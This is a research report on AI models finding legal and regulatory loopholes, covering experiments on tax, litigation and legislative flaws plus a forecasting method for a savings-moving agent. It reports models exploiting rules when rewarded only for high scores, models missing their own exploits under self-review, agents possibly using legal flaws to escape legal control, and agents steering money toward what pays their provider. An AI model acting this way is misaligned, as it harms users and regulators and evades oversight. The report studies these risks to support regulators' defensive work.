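The same model often refused when the researchers asked it directly to hack the rules, but it almost never refused when they asked for a high score under those rules, even though its plans exploited the same kinds of weakness. Whether a model refuses depends mainly on how harmful the request sounds, and "earn the best return on my savings" sounds harmless. Schneier likewise suggests in his CyberScoop essay *AI doesn't have to go rogue to break the world* (2026) that the greatest danger may be machines that do exactly what people ask.

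The trained model was also poor at criticising its own work, flagging only 37 per cent of its loopholes as exploitative when asked to review them. It did best on plans with obvious legal or ethical wording, and poorly on unclear procedures and on effects that arise when institutions interact. Problems of these latter kinds produced the Synapse losses and the gap in Uber's insurance.

Heavier penalties for breaking a rule, another obvious safeguard, have little effect on a plan that complies with it. *Superintelligence and Law* argues that the threat of sanctions will not stop an AI from pursuing lawful profit through loopholes, and the experiments give this some support. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in their scoring criteria by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still recovered most of the historical ones.

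*LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulates a different kind of exploitation, the abuse of court procedure. A plaintiff and a defendant choose among 13 moves, such as requesting documents, filing motions or offering to settle, before a judge who may be strict or permissive. Badhe compared four kinds of player, measuring how often each won and how far it raised the other side's costs, delayed the case or pressed for settlement with a weak claim.

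| Player | Win rate, counting a settlement as half | Average exploit score, permissive and strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 74% | 1.0 and 1.1 |
| Learns a tactic, then asks a language model for the move | 57% | 1.2 and 0.9 |
| Language model alone | 43% | 10.9 and 10.4 |
| Rules written by hand | 25% | 23.2 and 25.1 |

The player that won most often used far less of this pressure than the one that lost most often, so abusive tactics did not help players win in this simulation. Badhe still warns that some moves, such as repeated requests for documents, are valid individually but harmful together. Badhe also concludes that stricter sanctions restrain these tactics, but the reported averages do not show this. The exploit score was 24.6 when the judge's tendency to punish was 0.10 and 25.7 when it was 0.90. Badhe has not compared the simulation with real court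 cases, so neither result is strong evidence about actual litigation.

### Searching across several countries' laws

Most of the gaps described so far came from rules in different regimes, and only a few experiments involve gaps of that kind. The closest is a study of international tax, *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025). From about 2000 to 2020, multinational companies avoided billions of dollars in tax with the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which routed payments for the use of a patent or brand through several countries. It worked partly because some countries decided whether to tax a company by where it operated, while others went by where its managers were.

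Fratrič and colleagues translated American, German, Dutch, Irish and Bermudan rules into a formal language that a program can follow. A simulated company owned a patent and could create subsidiaries, license the patent to them or transfer it. The program tried many sequences of these steps and calculated the tax for each.

The researchers then kept only the plans in which the company traded in all four large markets, where its revenue was fixed in advance. These plans had the same economic substance, so under consistent rules they should all have left roughly the same profit after tax. But when the researchers ranked the plans by profit, it fell in steep steps, and each step suggested a different way of avoiding tax. This tests directly for regulatory arbitrage, because the business is held constant and only the rules can explain the differences in profit.

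Next, the researchers counted how often each law appeared in the most profitable plans. Two Dutch provisions came up almost three times per plan in the top group and less than once in the others. A separate program summarised the structure that the top plans shared, and its summary described the core of the known scheme.

The method produces an explanation that a tax official can check, since every step refers to a particular law. But the researchers knew which scheme they were looking for. They chose the countries and the laws, and they told the last program which relationships between companies to consider. Language models also could not yet reliably translate legal rules into the formal language, and people still had to do much of the work. Newer models are probably better at this.

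Some of the rule systems in SocioHack span legal regimes. One concerns multinational companies that shift profits between countries, and the trained model recovered 80 per cent of its fixes. The model recovered 90 per cent of the fixes in the bankruptcy environment, which draws on the "Texas two-step", in which a company uses a Texas law on dividing companies to place its liabilities in a new company, which then files for federal bankruptcy. One of the ten types of planted loophole arises when several sets of rules coexist and a company complies with whichever suits it. By contrast, LegalSim loads bankruptcy, patent, tax and immigration rules as separate files, so its players work under one set at a time.

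None of these tests combines liability, financial and consumer-protection law, and in all of them people had already chosen which rules to consider together. Choosing those rules is much of the difficulty. A set of 1,000 rules contains about 41 billion possible groups of four, and checking them all at one cent each would cost roughly $414 million. A practical search therefore has to start from an activity or a likely profit, as the forecasting procedure in the next section does.

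An Australian case shows how hard it can be to notice a problem created by a combination of laws. Since 1901 the constitution has barred people who hold another country's citizenship from sitting in parliament, but whether someone holds it depends on the other country's law. In 2017 several members discovered that they were foreign citizens, some of them by descent. The deputy prime minister lost his seat, and the government's majority was at risk. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) uses the case as the model for a new category of risk, a previously unknown legal flaw that immediately causes serious disruption and takes weeks or months to repair. *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* (Diakopoulos, 2026) adds the concern that agents could use such flaws to escape legal control of their own actions.

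### Separating real loopholes from false ones

A search that produces hundreds of supposed loopholes is useful only if somebody can tell which ones work. The best evidence on this comes from *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025). Its dataset, Shelter Check, contains 36 American tax-minimisation strategies, 29 of them from the Internal Revenue Service's list of abusive transactions. Public accounts deliberately omit the details, so a tax expert spent at least nine hours reconstructing and checking each strategy. Many such experts charge more than $1,000 an hour.

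For each strategy, the researchers also replaced one step so that the strategy would certainly fail. They asked four models whether the altered version was arguably viable, roughly the standard a taxpayer must meet to avoid a penalty. OpenAI's o3 wrongly accepted 12 of the 36 altered strategies, Gemini 2.5 accepted 14, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20, and Llama 3.3, an older open model, accepted 31.

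When asked whether the strategy was correct, the three stronger models accepted none of the altered versions. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had rewritten the altered steps until those models rejected them all.

If a tax agency asked o3 to screen 1,000 machine-written strategies, 100 of them viable, o3 would accept about 97 of the viable ones and 300 of the 900 bad ones at the rates in the study. Only about a quarter of the accepted strategies would be viable. The figure of 100 is hypothetical, and the study's altered strategies were designed to look plausible, so ordinary bad ideas might be easier to reject.

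Writing a strategy was harder than judging one. Given the relevant laws, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, o1-preview produced a fully working strategy in 11 of 36 attempts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in seven. An expert graded the attempts because the AI graders agreed poorly with the expert on whole strategies. One of o1-preview's successes appeared to be new. It combined existing provisions in an unexpected way and avoided a restriction that Congress had written to stop a similar manoeuvre. The researchers found no earlier version in court decisions, IRS documents or other sources, although a private adviser may have thought of it without publishing it.

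In December 2022 the same three researchers predicted that AI would generate such strategies from the text of tax law alone. In *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025), they wrote that "that day has arrived". They were right that AI could generate such strategies, but they had still chosen which provisions to put in the prompt.

In a harder test by Sadler and Sherburn, volunteer lawyers altered real legislation so that it still read naturally but no longer achieved its purpose. In one example, small changes to some definitions legalised conduct that the act was meant to prohibit. Six models compared the altered act with the original and looked for serious failures. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the planted flaw in 10 per cent of attempts, and o3 found it in 6.67 per cent. The margin of error for the best score was 13.5 percentage points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

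The difference from SocioHack's 61 per cent is largely due to how the two tests were designed. In SocioHack, a model read a short description of the rules, saw how it would be scored and wrote 60 plans, any of which could match any of several amendments. In Legal Zero-Days, a model had to trace definitions through long legal texts to find the one flaw listed in the answer key, and it got no credit for finding a different real flaw.

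### Whether the models found the loopholes or remembered them

The main objection to this research is that most of the loopholes were already well known. Journalists, courts and law professors had written about the drug-patent and bankruptcy cases for years before anyone trained the models. A model that has read about a loophole and its repair can reproduce both without being able to find new loopholes.

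The drug-patent example shows how hard it is to tell the difference. Under American law, a brand-name drug company can delay approval of a generic copy for 30 months by suing the rival that wants to sell it. The first loophole the SocioHack model found was stacking several such delays, which Congress limited to one in 2003. Next it found that companies could pay generic makers to stay off the market, a practice the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 could violate competition law. Later it found ways to prolong a monopoly through new versions of an old drug. Bills against some of these practices were before Congress in 2025 but have not passed.

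Liu and colleagues present this as a model replaying real reforms in order and then continuing past them. They call the match a tendency, not a guarantee, and describe it for only one of the 32 real cases. The model may have found the most profitable loopholes first, and Congress may have fixed the most costly ones first for the same reason. The model may also have started with the loopholes that people had written about most. Even the unpassed reforms addressed known problems, because lawyers had argued about new versions of old drugs long before 2025.

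Other evidence suggests that the model did not rely on memory alone. The invented worlds contain no real institutions to recognise, yet the untrained model recovered 60.6 per cent of the loopholes there, more than under the real rules. The trained model recovered 52.1 per cent, so training gave no advantage in those worlds. Liu and colleagues attribute this to each invented system having its weakness concentrated in one place, where a single round of guesses can find it. A language model also generated the planted loopholes from a list of textbook types, and they may be the kind that another language model would think of first.

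| Test | Could the model have read the answer? | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| SocioHack, real rules | Yes, in news reports and legal articles | 61% of fixes recovered |
| SocioHack, invented worlds | No, but another AI model wrote the loopholes | 61%, by the untrained model |
| Tax simulation by Fratrič and colleagues | The search program had read nothing, but the researchers knew the scheme | Known scheme found |
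| Shelter Check, writing strategies | In outline, since public accounts omit the details | 11 of 36 worked |
| Legal Zero-Days | The original act, but not the planted flaw | 10% of attempts |

Blair-Stanek and colleagues argue that memorisation played a limited part in their results, because a model that had memorised the strategies would have scored much better than 11 out of 36. This is a reasonable argument against memorisation of complete strategies, but a model could still have memorised the general idea of a scheme and failed on the details.

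A fairer test would limit the model to what people knew before they found each loophole. Researchers would train a model only on text published before a cutoff date and give it all the laws then in force, without choosing the relevant ones. The model would predict which 20 loopholes were most likely to lead to a business and who would profit from each, and the researchers would compare its list with later events. The text would have to stop before the December 2013 crash to test ride-hailing insurance, and in 2010, when Congress passed the cap, to test the card-fee exemption.

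The cases should also include loopholes that had little effect, such as Bayern's memberless company, and warnings that proved exaggerated, such as the predicted wave of crowdfunding fraud. Otherwise a model that predicted trouble everywhere would score highly.

Such a test would be expensive, and a poor result would be hard to interpret. A model trained only on text up to 2010 would have learned from much less text than a modern one, so it might miss a loophole because it reasoned badly, even if the loophole was foreseeable. Telling a modern model to ignore everything after 2010 would be cheaper but probably unreliable, as the warning to jurors was in the drawbridge experiment.

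Researchers could instead record a current model's predictions about an act passed after its training ended and check them later. For the four cases in this report, the wait would have ranged from zero to 26 years. Sadler and Sherburn propose a faster version, in which lawyers draft a new bill that fits into existing law and hide flaws in it. Even models with internet access could not look up the answers. But this would test whether a model can find planted flaws, not unintended gaps like the one money market funds used.

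The best evidence that models can find unrecorded loopholes is from Germany. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Hacking the Law*, quotes researchers who used language models to identify "a substantial number of vulnerabilities" in German law that, to their knowledge, nobody had recorded before. If they are right, the models were not repeating known loopholes. The researchers published only a selection that they thought would cause no serious harm if used. However, the quoted passage gives no count of wrong suggestions, and the researchers expect courts to handle most exploits through interpretation.

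No group appears to have rerun the 2025 tests with the much stronger models available in late 2026. These models would probably improve considerably on both the 10 per cent result in Legal Zero-Days and the rate of false acceptances in Shelter Check, so those figures are poor estimates of what AI can do now.

### Regulators with the same tools

Regulators could run the same searches on a draft law, before companies can profit from any loopholes in it. Liu and colleagues suggest training a model against a proposed rule to expose weaknesses, with legal experts checking the results. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 of their strategies to IRS researchers but published only five, so that the full set would not help people avoid tax.

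Software companies already verify programs with tools that use mathematical logic, which Shapiro (2026) describes in *Posting Through the Singularity*. Microsoft used one to catch faults in device drivers, a common cause of Windows crashes, before the drivers shipped. Fratrič and colleagues' tax model applies the same approach to law, and they hope public bodies could eventually use it to evaluate every new law.

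Cheap searches would also help with laws already in force, because a harmless combination of laws can become profitable to exploit later, as happened with money market funds. Governments would not pay lawyers to review every old combination each time interest rates moved, but they could afford to have a model recheck a short list.

Schneier expects defenders to gain the advantage in software eventually, because they can find and fix flaws before release. He is much less hopeful about law, because a software company can issue a fix in days, while a country usually takes years to amend its tax code, and lobbyists press legislators to keep profitable loopholes open. His example is the American "carried interest" loophole, which lets investment managers pay a lower tax rate on much of their income and which several administrations have tried and failed to close.

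The histories of derivatives, stablecoin rewards and sports contracts support his pessimism, since officials would have learned little from an AI search that they had not already heard. A search might have helped considerably with ride-hailing insurance, where the failure was a lack of foresight.

A regulator would also need better repairs than the ones in SocioHack. Liu and colleagues ran five of the real rule systems for 100 rounds instead of ten. New loopholes kept accumulating, 64 of them in the drug-patent case, because many of the automatic repairs blocked a plan's wording but left the underlying weakness. Later plans often reworded the same method to comply with the new rule, much as lenders settled on exactly four instalments.

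The repairs had some effect. Scores peaked early in most of the five systems, and in the last round four of the systems had no plan that passed all the accumulated rules. By then the drug-patent rules included 58 extra constraints. The simulation did not measure how much so many constraints would burden companies that had never tried to exploit the original rule.

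## A procedure for forecasting the next gap, worked through

The procedure below begins with one activity and the rules that might apply to it, and ends with forecasts that anyone can check later.

1. List the regimes that might apply to the activity, and write down the trigger of each.
2. Mark each trigger as met, not met or met only in part.
3. Take the regimes two at a time and look for a harm that neither would deal with.
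4. Work out who would profit, and what has recently become cheap or lawful that was not before.
5. Write down what customers will wrongly assume.
6. Write questions that have a date and a yes-or-no answer, and give each a probability.

The questions about profit and customers' mistakes are based on two established methods, horizon scanning and scenario work. Horizon scanning is an organised search for early signs of change. In scenario work, analysts describe several possible futures and ask how well a policy would hold up in each. The DRCF used both for its paper on AI agents. Its staff did desk research, wrote scenarios, held workshops with specialists from the four regulators and invited outsiders to comment. The dated questions come from forecasting tournaments, in which many people give probabilities for the same events and the organisers score the forecasts.

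Listing triggers and pairing regimes has no such backing. It comes from the four historical cases, so it may have the same selection bias as other lessons from famous successes, and nobody has tested it.

### An agent that moves spare cash

Suppose an American household has $10,000 that it does not need this week. Each day, an agent compares savings accounts, money market funds and stablecoin rewards, moves the cash to whichever pays most, and brings some back before bills are due. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* describes agents that would do this across banks.

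Parts of this product already exist. The brokerage Public offers an agent that moves cash between a customer's Public accounts, such as by sweeping anything above $5,000 into a higher-yield account every week. Its website lists transfers from outside banks as "coming soon". For businesses, Meow's *Which platforms let an AI agent move idle cash* describes three levels of permission, from read-only access to full autonomy. Households are further behind. Curinos' *How AI Agents Could Reshape Competition for Bank Deposits* finds that most current use is closer to searching for rates than to moving money. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI had trained its ChatGPT Agent to refuse bank transfers.

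Daily moves would add little to the household's income. Switching from the average savings account, at 0.38 per cent, to Coinbase's 3.5 per cent earns an extra $312 a year. Moving again to an account paying 3.6 per cent would add less than 3 cents a day. If the money earns nothing for one day while it moves, the household loses 96 cents and needs 35 days to recover it. A sensible agent would therefore make one large move and few others, apart from transfers to pay bills.

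### The trigger matrix

The table compares five rules across the three places where the agent might put the money. Deposit insurance has two rows because a separate rule covers the companies that place deposits.

| Rule | Trigger | Bank account | Money market fund | Stablecoin rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit insurance | A bank fails while holding the customer's deposit | Met, up to $250,000 a bank | Not met | Not met |
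| Deposit-broker rule | A business can move other people's money between insured banks | Probably met, but the rule protects the insurance fund | Not met | Not met |
| Adviser law | Paid advice about securities | Not met | Probably met | Probably not met |
| Payments law | A transfer the customer did not authorise | Met for theft, but not for the agent's mistakes | As for bank accounts, with an exemption for many purchases of securities | Mostly not met |
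| Stablecoin interest ban | An issuer pays interest to holders | Not met | Not met | Met in part, because the issuer's money reaches customers through an exchange |

A deposit broker is a business that places other people's money in insured banks. Regulators worry that weak banks will use such money to grow quickly, so a bank without ample capital needs permission to take it or cannot take it at all. Under the rule in the eCFR, a company can count as a broker if it has legal authority to move a customer's deposit from one insured bank to another. The provider of a cash-moving agent would probably count as one unless an exception applied. But the rule restricts banks and offers no remedy to a household whose agent chose badly.

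The provider could also avoid this trigger by having the agent only propose transfers and leaving the customer to make them. Without authority to move the money, the provider would be a broker only if it negotiated the account's terms or engaged in "matchmaking". The FDIC explained in an appeal decision that matchmaking means proposing where to put deposits based on the objectives of both the depositor and particular banks. An agent would fall outside this definition if it considered only its user's interests, but might meet it if it steered deposits to banks that wanted them.

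FDIC staff had already tried to widen the test. In *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Unsafe and Unsound Banking Practices*, Doreen Eberley (2024) recommended that the agency's board replace matchmaking with a broader category. According to Deloitte's *FDIC issues proposal on brokered deposit restrictions* (2024), the new category would have covered anyone who proposed or determined where deposits went, including through an algorithm. The FDIC withdrew the proposal in March 2025, and the matchmaking test was still in the rule in July 2026. The definition matters a great deal to banks because it determines how many of their deposits count as brokered. Deloitte notes that a 2020 rewrite cut that total by nearly $350 billion, more than 30 per cent.

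Adviser law covers advice about securities. Shares in a money market fund are securities, but bank deposits generally are not, and the GENIUS Act excluded payment stablecoins from the definition. A provider could therefore reduce its risk of needing an adviser's licence by dropping the funds and keeping the stablecoins. Its customers would lose an SEC-supervised option and keep one without deposit insurance. This is regulatory arbitrage, although a provider might do it only because its lawyers advised caution.

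The interest ban applies only to issuers, so it doesn't cover the agent. Even the OCC's stricter proposal let companies unconnected to an issuer offer rewards, according to Paul Hastings' *OCC Proposed Rule Under the GENIUS Act*. The final rule applies to banks and other issuers, according to the summary Newsroom America published, and a company that only moves a customer's coins is neither a bank nor an issuer.

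### Pairing the rules

Five rules make ten pairs, and most of the pairs leave only harmless gaps. For example, neither deposit insurance law nor adviser law requires anyone to recommend a suitable bank account, but a household in the wrong insured account keeps its savings and loses some interest.

The interest ban and adviser law are a worse combination because together they let a provider steer a household's savings towards rewards without a licensed adviser's duty to check that this suits the household.

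Payments law and deposit insurance both leave uncovered a kind of loss that people have already suffered without agents. In March 2023 Circle disclosed that $3.3 billion of the reserves behind USDC was at Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. The coin fell to about 88 cents and recovered within days. If an agent with instructions to protect its user's savings had sold $10,000 of USDC at that price, the household would have lost $1,200. Payments law would probably treat the sale as authorised. Deposit insurance would not pay, because the household had no deposit at the bank. An April 2026 proposal would also make explicit that insurance on a stablecoin's reserves does not pass through to the coin's holders (FDIC, 2026).

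The same loss falls outside the other three rules. Comparing rules in pairs is therefore only a shortcut for finding a candidate gap, and the analyst should then check the harm against every row. Money market funds depended on at least four rules, so a search that stopped at pairs could have missed them.

### Who profits and what customers misunderstand

The household gains up to $312 a year, and its old bank loses about the same. The provider could charge a subscription or collect a fee from the institution that receives the money. If a small bank paid 0.25% a year on new deposits, each household with $10,000 would bring in $25 a year, and a million households would bring in $25 million. This example is hypothetical, but similar businesses have grown large. McKinsey reports that the deposit marketplace Raisin has attracted more than $80 billion. Users of Yu'e Bao, a money market fund inside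 a Chinese payment app, had moved $268 billion into it by 2017, four years after its launch. That year its manager cut the limit on each person's holdings from 1 million yuan to 100,000.

The Federal Reserve used to limit most savings accounts to six convenient transfers or withdrawals a month, which would have blocked the agent. It dropped the limit in April 2020 so that people could reach their savings during the pandemic, though some banks still apply one. That made a daily sweep between savings accounts lawful more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. Today the main obstacles are banks that refuse agents access and slow transfers between banks.

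Customers are most likely to be wrong about whether their cash is insured. A household that has watched its cash move between two insured banks for months may not notice that a move to an exchange ends the protection, because the balance in the app looks the same. Yotta's savers made a similar mistake, though they had less warning. The household may also assume that the provider would cover the loss from a bad move.

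Some customers will assume the agent picks the best rate for them, but it might pick the one that pays its provider. A regulator could test for this by giving agents identical households and comparing their choices with published rates.

### An illustrative probability

The next four probabilities are guesses that illustrate the method. Say there is a 0.8 chance that by the end of 2028 a mainstream product can move a household's cash among unrelated institutions without approval for each transfer. If so, say there is a 0.6 chance that it makes money. Given both, the chance that no regime holds anyone responsible for a bad transfer might be 0.5. Given all three, the chance that the gap stays open for two more years might be 0.7.

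The product is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 0.17. The 0.5 is the least certain. The SEC might treat the whole service as investment advice because one option is a fund, or the CFPB might decide that the provider is a financial institution under Regulation E. The 0.7 is based on how slowly American lawmakers have acted on stablecoin rewards, but it could be too high, because agencies can act without Congress. After the CLARITY Act stalled in September, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC went ahead with their own measures, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto Lost Its Clarity. Here’s How Industry and Government Are Rebuilding* (2026).

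An analyst can also make any gap look unlikely by splitting the forecast into more conditions. Adding a fifth condition with a probability of 0.7, such as "customers trust the agent", would cut the estimate to 0.12, even if the analyst had already accounted for trust in the earlier probabilities.

Treating the four guesses as separate when they share a cause produces an error in the opposite direction. Suppose officials in Washington are equally likely to be friendly or hostile to AI agents over the next few years. Friendly officials would press banks to admit agents, and would tolerate rewards, read their own rules narrowly and leave openings alone. Hostile officials would do the reverse. The table uses invented numbers for each case that average to the original guesses.

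| Condition | Friendly officials | Hostile officials | Average | Correct probability, given the conditions above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Profitable | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Claimed by no regime | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Still open two years later | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.17 if multiplied | 0.28 |

The correct probability is 0.28, the average of 0.54 and 0.03, whereas multiplying the averages gives 0.17. The later conditions should get higher probabilities because officials are more likely to be friendly if an agent has already become feasible and profitable. People find this adjustment hard and tend to write down the average instead.

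A shared cause also makes gaps appear together. An analyst who lists ten possible gaps that all depend on the same officials doesn't have ten independent chances of being right. The same change of administration affected sports contracts, pay-in-four loans and the FDIC's record-keeping rule within about a year.

### Dated questions and the Brier score

"Agents will disrupt savings" is impossible to mark right or wrong. Three better questions for the cash-moving agent are:

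- By 31 December 2027, will OpenAI, Anthropic or Google let American consumers' assistants move money between unrelated institutions without approval for each transfer?
- By 31 December 2028, will the FDIC state publicly whether the provider of such an agent is a deposit broker?
- By 31 December 2028, will a federal agency or a state attorney general take action against a provider over household cash that its agent moved?

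Forecasts in the press often need rewriting before anyone can score them. EconoTimes' *Chalom Expects CLARITY Act to Remain Stalled Until 2028* (2026) reports that Joseph Chalom, chief executive of the crypto company Sharplink, expects the act to stay stalled until 2028. The current bill lapses on 3 January 2027, but a new Congress could introduce another. A fair question to score would be whether the president signs a law setting federal rules for crypto markets by 31 December 2027. Chalom's answer is evidently no, but he gives no probability, so it is unclear how much to penalise him if he is wrong.

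The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the usual way of scoring such forecasts in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and the forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. (Brier's original version also adds the squared error on "no", which doubles every score.)

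Suppose an analyst gives the three questions above probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the first event happens. The squared errors are 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01, so the Brier score is 0.07. Someone who answered 0.5 every time would score 0.25. An analyst who answered 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 would score about 0.28, worse than always answering 0.5, because of the confident miss on the second question.

A low score is easy to get when the events are rare. If ten openings in a thousand grow into something large, a forecaster who says "never" every time scores 0.01 and is useless. The fair comparison is with a forecaster who gives every opening a 1 per cent chance, which scores slightly better than "never". We also can't tell from one result whether 0.17 or 0.28 was the better estimate for the cash-moving agent. It would take a few hundred similar forecasts to tell which kind of estimate was more accurate,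 and nobody has recorded that many forecasts of legal gaps.

### How accurate forecasters have been

Over about two decades, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates on political and economic events from 284 experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Their accuracy on events five years away was close to chance. This is discouraging for forecasting gaps, because the four historical cases took up to 26 years to develop.

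Forecasters did better in a later tournament, which a US intelligence research agency ran between 2011 and 2015 with several hundred questions on subjects such as elections, treaties and wars. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, beat the others by selecting the best forecasters, putting them in teams and giving them feedback. About an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 10 per cent. Most of the questions had an answer within a year.

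Forecasting tournaments show that people can estimate probabilities well for questions somebody else has written. With legal gaps, the main difficulty is thinking of the question. In 2010 a skilled forecaster could have estimated the chance that small banks would keep higher card fees, because Bernanke and senators were discussing it. Nobody seems to have asked whether those fees would pay for free accounts at companies that were not banks.

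### What regulatory sandboxes revealed

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product on a limited number of real customers under a regulator's supervision. The FCA opened the first well-known one in 2016. According to its 2017 review, it accepted 50 of the 146 applications in the first two rounds, and about 90 per cent of the firms in the first round were moving towards a wider launch.

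The most useful discovery was that several firms could not get a bank account, particularly those that used blockchain technology or wanted to offer payments. A lawyer comparing statutes would not have found this, because the obstacle was outside the FCA's rulebook and no statute was responsible for it. The same kind of obstacle now stops agents from moving cash, and Bayern's memberless company would have met it too.

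Sandboxes are a poor way to find the gaps that do most damage. Companies choose whether to apply, and one that profits from legal uncertainty has little reason to ask a regulator to resolve it. Uber, for example, began without asking. A small, closely supervised test also cannot show what happens when millions of people use a product or when nobody checks the ledger. The best-known statistical study of the British sandbox, by Giulio Cornelli and colleagues, measured how much money firms raised afterwards, not how many legal problems the tests uncovered.

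Mills recommends expanding the FCA's AI Lab, which supports companies that are testing AI. A trial of the cash-moving agent there would show whether customers notice when their money leaves insured accounts, which legal analysis can't show.

### What joint forums caught and missed

Joint forums of regulators should be good at spotting gaps, since each member knows a different regime. Their record is mixed.

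In November 1999 the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, considered the gap in derivatives regulation that Born had warned about. It recommended widening the gap by excluding most private derivatives deals between sophisticated parties from the law the CFTC enforces, and Congress did so the next year.

The same working group did better with stablecoins. In November 2021, with the FDIC and the OCC, it warned that they were vulnerable to runs and advised Congress to let only insured banks issue them. In 2025, Congress allowed other companies to issue them too. Likewise, after the SEC failed to agree on reforms to money market funds, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Dodd-Frank created, proposed in 2012 that the funds hold capital or let their share prices float. The SEC adopted weaker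 rules in 2014.

Synapse was a clear miss. In June 2023 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC jointly published guidance on how banks should manage outside companies. Less than a year later, Evolve could not tell from its own books who owned the money it held. The guidance told banks to oversee their partners but did not require a second copy of the ledger.

In this small sample, forums are fairly good at recognising dangers that resemble old ones, such as runs, but poor at noticing missing operational duties. The sample leaves out any gap that a forum closed before a business formed around it, so it probably understates how useful forums are.

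Their membership also limits them, because the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which writes Britain's deposit-protection rules, does not belong to the DRCF. A British version of the cash-moving agent would cross the line between the PRA's remit and the forum's every time it moved money out of a bank. The forum's starting point, that existing law covers agents, also makes overlaps easier to see than gaps. According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, the forum's members plan more horizon scanning in 2026/27 on the interfaces between users, firms and digital services. Mills recommends stronger coordination across the whole financial system.

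An agency sometimes points out a gap before it causes losses. Radar Digital's *FDIC points to gap in US stablecoin law* (2026) reported that in early December 2026 the FDIC asked Congress to clarify who would pay if a bank that issues stablecoins without insured deposits failed. The agency does not want to use its insurance fund for banks that have not contributed to it. No such bank has failed yet, so Congress can still settle the question before anyone loses money.

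### Early signals

For the cash-moving agent, the clearest signal would be a large assistant that stops refusing bank transfers, or a broker such as Public that starts moving money in and out of other institutions. Either would raise the feasibility estimate from 0.8 to nearly 1.

A referral fee from a bank or crypto exchange to an assistant's provider would show that somebody expects to profit. The fee would probably appear in company filings or affiliate terms before any regulator mentioned it. Complaints from competitors are useful for the same reason. Banks have already told regulators that agents could drain idle deposits, which suggests that they take the prospect seriously, though they also have an interest in exaggerating it.

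The OCC's first individual decisions on rewards after 18 January 2027 will show how much of the stablecoin option survives. An FDIC letter on whether an agent's provider is a deposit broker would also matter, though it would not protect the household. The last warning regulators usually get is a group of customers who wrongly believed they had insurance, so even a few complaints to the CFPB that mention both an assistant and a frozen balance would deserve attention.

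### When agents find the openings themselves

In the four historical cases, a founder or a company had to notice an opening, raise money and persuade customers to follow. That took time and left traces such as investors, advertising and lobbyists. A household that asks a general-purpose agent for the best return on its cash may enter a gap even though nobody planned a business there. In the SocioHack experiments, a model rewarded for good results looked for such openings without being told to.

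Some rules work because getting around them is tedious, and agents also remove that obstacle. Roll Call reported that, under the OCC's final rule, exchanges might still reward customers who join a "liquidity pool". Users of these pools deposit two or more stablecoins for other people to swap, and earn trading fees. Few households would bother, but an agent could do it in seconds to qualify for a higher rate. The household would then bear a risk it didn't know about. If one of the coins lost its value, traders would swap it into the pool and take the sound coin out.

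The other change is speed, which might leave a regulator hours to respond instead of months. Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day in March 2023. Agents would move the same amount if 4.2 million households each let one move $10,000, and they could all act on the same morning because many of them would run on the same few models. Mills warns that shared models could produce herding, and that continuous movement of money could, in theory, change how banks price savings.

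Supervisors would need to watch transactions across firms, because no single company would see the pattern. Mills recommends that the FCA build AI tools for this, and considers full autonomy in financial services unlikely. Yet a provider can close a gap much faster than a legislature can. OpenAI or Anthropic, for example, could change all its assistants within days so that they never move savings out of insured accounts without a warning, provided it had noticed the problem and had a reason to fix it.
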